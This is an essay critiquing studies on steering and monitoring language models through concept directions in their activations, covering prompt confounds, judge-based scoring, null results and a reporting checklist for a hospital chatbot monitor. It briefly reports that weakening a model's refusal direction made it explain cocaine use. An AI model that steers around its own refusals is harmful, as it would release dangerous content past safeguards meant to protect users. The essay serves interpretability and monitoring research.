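*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (*Science*, February 2026) uses a method that Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues described in *Aggregate and conquer* (2025). The method trains a nonlinear classifier on each layer's activations and takes from it the direction that most affects the classifier's output.

MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* quotes Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the study's leaders, as saying that language models "have these concepts in them, but they're not all actively exposed". The prompts behind this claim matter because it is about models in general.

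*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) reuses the study's training data and describes it in detail.

| Part of the design | What the researchers used |
|---|---|
| Concepts | 512, in five classes: fears, experts, moods, personas and people who love a certain place |
| Positive prompts | An instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", followed by a question about a general statement such as "Life is what you make of it" |
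| Negative prompts | The same question about other statements, with no instruction |
| Prompts per concept | 400, half of them with the instruction |
| Wordings of each concept | One |
| Test of the 512 directions | Steered answers to five questions per class, judged by GPT-4o |
| Tests of detection | Seven labelled benchmarks for hallucination, harmful content, toxicity and truthfulness, in the 2025 version |

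Davarmanesh and colleagues do not say who wrote the instructions or the statements. MIT News describes the prompts slightly differently, as 100 "clearly related to conspiracies" and 100 others. If the researchers built this set the same way as their other sets, the first 100 prompts are about conspiracies only because an instruction tells the model to play a conspiracy theorist.

The 200 positive prompts for a concept contain 200 statements but only one wording of the concept, and adding more statements can't make up for this. With three times as many prompts and the original labelling method, the steering score went from 74.7% to 72.1% in one 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 83.0% to 83.4% in another.

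The negatives are a bigger weakness. The word "Personify" alone separates the two classes for fear of marriage, so the claim that the prompts are separable is true but uninformative. Suppose the instruction adds three parts to an activation: r for playing a role, f for fear and m for marriage. The negatives have none of them, so the difference of means is

r + f + m

and part of the "fear of marriage" direction is simply role-play. Now suppose half of the negatives say "Personify someone who is afraid of snakes" and the other half say "Personify someone who looks forward to marriage". If s stands for snakes and j for looking forward, the difference becomes

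(r + f + m) − [(r + f + s) + (r + j + m)]/2 = (f + m − s − j)/2

The role-play cancels out, while fear and marriage remain. The other fears in the study could supply many such negative prompts without any new writing. Rerunning the method would also take little computing time. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor, so all 512 concepts would take under nine hours.

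In the steering test, GPT-4o judged whether each answer expressed the concept. The researchers tried several steering strengths and counted the best result for each question. If an irrelevant direction had a 10% chance of passing at each strength, and the attempts were independent, it would pass at least once across six strengths 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). Testing random directions with the same number of attempts would show how much this inflates the scores. The effect is probably small here, because Davarmanesh and colleagues found that trying a wider range of strengths hardly changed the scores.

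The questions also make it easy for an answer to express the concept. For example, one question about fears is "What is the scariest thing in the world?" In one printed example of improved steering towards a fear of bacteria, the answer is "Tapeworms in contaminated water", which is close, but tapeworms are animals, not bacteria. The test is good evidence that the directions can push answers towards many fears, moods and personas when the question calls for such an answer, but weaker evidence that each direction captures exactly the concept in its name.

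The evidence that a model uses a direction is strongest for refusal. Chat models refuse some requests without being told to play a role, and in a UC San Diego study, weakening the refusal direction made a model explain how to use cocaine. This shows that the direction affects something the model ordinarily does. The main steering test for the 512 concepts only adds directions, rather than weakening them.

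The study's title also promises monitoring, but the detection benchmarks used separate training data and different concepts. They do not show whether the "fear of marriage" direction would detect a message from someone who is afraid of marrying. Testing that would require real messages from such people and messages from people who discuss marriage calmly.

On questions from HaluEval, a set of true and hallucinated answers, the best detector in the 2025 version was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o. However, the detector had trained on thousands of examples from the same dataset, so it could have learned that dataset's surface cues. Beaglehole and colleagues compared it with other probes and with language models, but a word-only baseline would have tested more directly whether it relied on those cues.

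They also used directions learned from those questions to detect hallucinations in more general replies. The best accuracy was 84.6%, on a test where another method that found almost none of the hallucinations still scored 67.3%. This is evidence that the directions also work on one other kind of text.

UC San Diego also quotes the finding that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". Rankings like this depend on the method as well as the models. With Davarmanesh and colleagues' full method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama passed 95% of the steering tests, while two 70-billion-parameter Llamas passed 73% and 83%. With three times the data, the two larger models passed 84% and 86%. These results don't establish that smaller models are more steerable, because the range of steering strengths also differed between the models. A claim about size would need a comparison that holds across several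 wordings and methods.

### When a probe finds nothing

The same follow-up shows how easily a researcher could conclude that a concept is missing. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The original study read activations at the closing marker. Davarmanesh and colleagues tried the others, then chose a token for each layer by how strongly the model's attention linked it to the instruction.

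They also changed the labels. An instruction to play someone afraid of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", yet the original method labelled both prompts 1. The new labels were the strength of the attention link. The table gives the percentage of steering questions passed by the 8-billion-parameter Llama. (Davarmanesh and colleagues call these figures shares of concepts, but their scoring rule averages over questions.)

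| Class | Closing marker | Opening marker | Token chosen by attention | Chosen token and new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3 | 74.5 | 72.7 | 91.5 |
| Places | 20.0 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 95.6 |
| Personas | 62.5 | 46.4 | 62.7 | 93.6 |
| Experts | 54.7 | 36.3 | 78.6 | 96.5 |
| Moods | 99.0 | 72.5 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| Average | 49.3 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 94.8 |

The score was 10.3% at the closing marker and 74.5% two tokens earlier. A researcher who read only the closing marker might have concluded that the model barely represents fears.

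A common safeguard is a positive control, a concept that the method is known to find. Moods would have been a misleading control here, because they scored 99.0% at the same token where fears scored 10.3%. The control should resemble the missing concept as closely as possible, so the control for a particular fear should be another fear.

A small set is another reason for caution. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.55 on ten positive and ten negative texts. By Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error, the 95% interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.81, so the concept could be quite easy to read. With 200 texts in each class, the interval is 0.49 to 0.61, which rules out a strong signal for that probe on that kind of text.

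A null result applies only to the kinds of text in the prompt set. If a probe trained on medical notes can't detect high stakes in them, there may still be a clear signal in tool calls. A careful researcher therefore reports a null result along with the texts, the layers and token positions, the method and the smallest effect that the test could have detected. For example, a researcher could usefully report finding no direction for fear in 400 role-play prompts at the closing marker, but would be wrong to conclude that the model does not represent fear.

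### What to report

Readers can judge most of these claims only if the study describes its prompts in enough detail. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) prints the human-written definitions of all 20 of its concepts. A reader could check a reply against, for example, the definition that describes a model that begins or ends most replies by apologising for its limitations as an AI, even when its information is correct.

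According to an accompanying web page, *Concept definitions*, GPT-5 used each definition to write five pairs of contrasting prompts, 100 questions for finding the direction, and 100 for testing it. Counting prompts and questions separately is useful because it shows readers that each contrast has only five wordings.

The list below fits on one page. The entries are for an invented study of a monitor for a hospital's chatbot.

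| Report | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | English messages that patients sent to this hospital's chatbot between January and June, with the share of each of five kinds |
| Definition | "A message is high-stakes if acting on a wrong reply could seriously injure someone." Two people labelled 200 messages separately and agreed on 91%. |
| Sources | 300 messages drawn at random within each kind from the logs, and 200 written by a named model, with the full request |
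| Frames | The model wrote 50 scenarios in four wordings each. The logged messages are as patients sent them. |
| Negatives | Half of each kind. Most concern the same complaints as the positives, and the rest are ordinary messages. |
| Independent items | 350, made up of 300 messages from different patients and 50 scenarios |
| Surface baselines | Words alone 0.71 and length alone 0.56, on the same split where the probe scores 0.93 |
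| Results per kind | AUROC with each kind left out of training: symptoms 0.94, medicines 0.92, test results 0.90, appointments 0.88, mental health 0.66, with the number of test messages and an interval for each |
| Released texts | All 200 model-written messages, the labels, the code and the exact prompt files. The logs stay private, but the hospital will run other researchers' probes on them. |

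With these entries, the researchers could claim that the probe detects high stakes in four of the five kinds without being trained on that kind. They would have to exclude mental health from that claim, and they couldn't yet say that the chatbot uses the direction when it replies.
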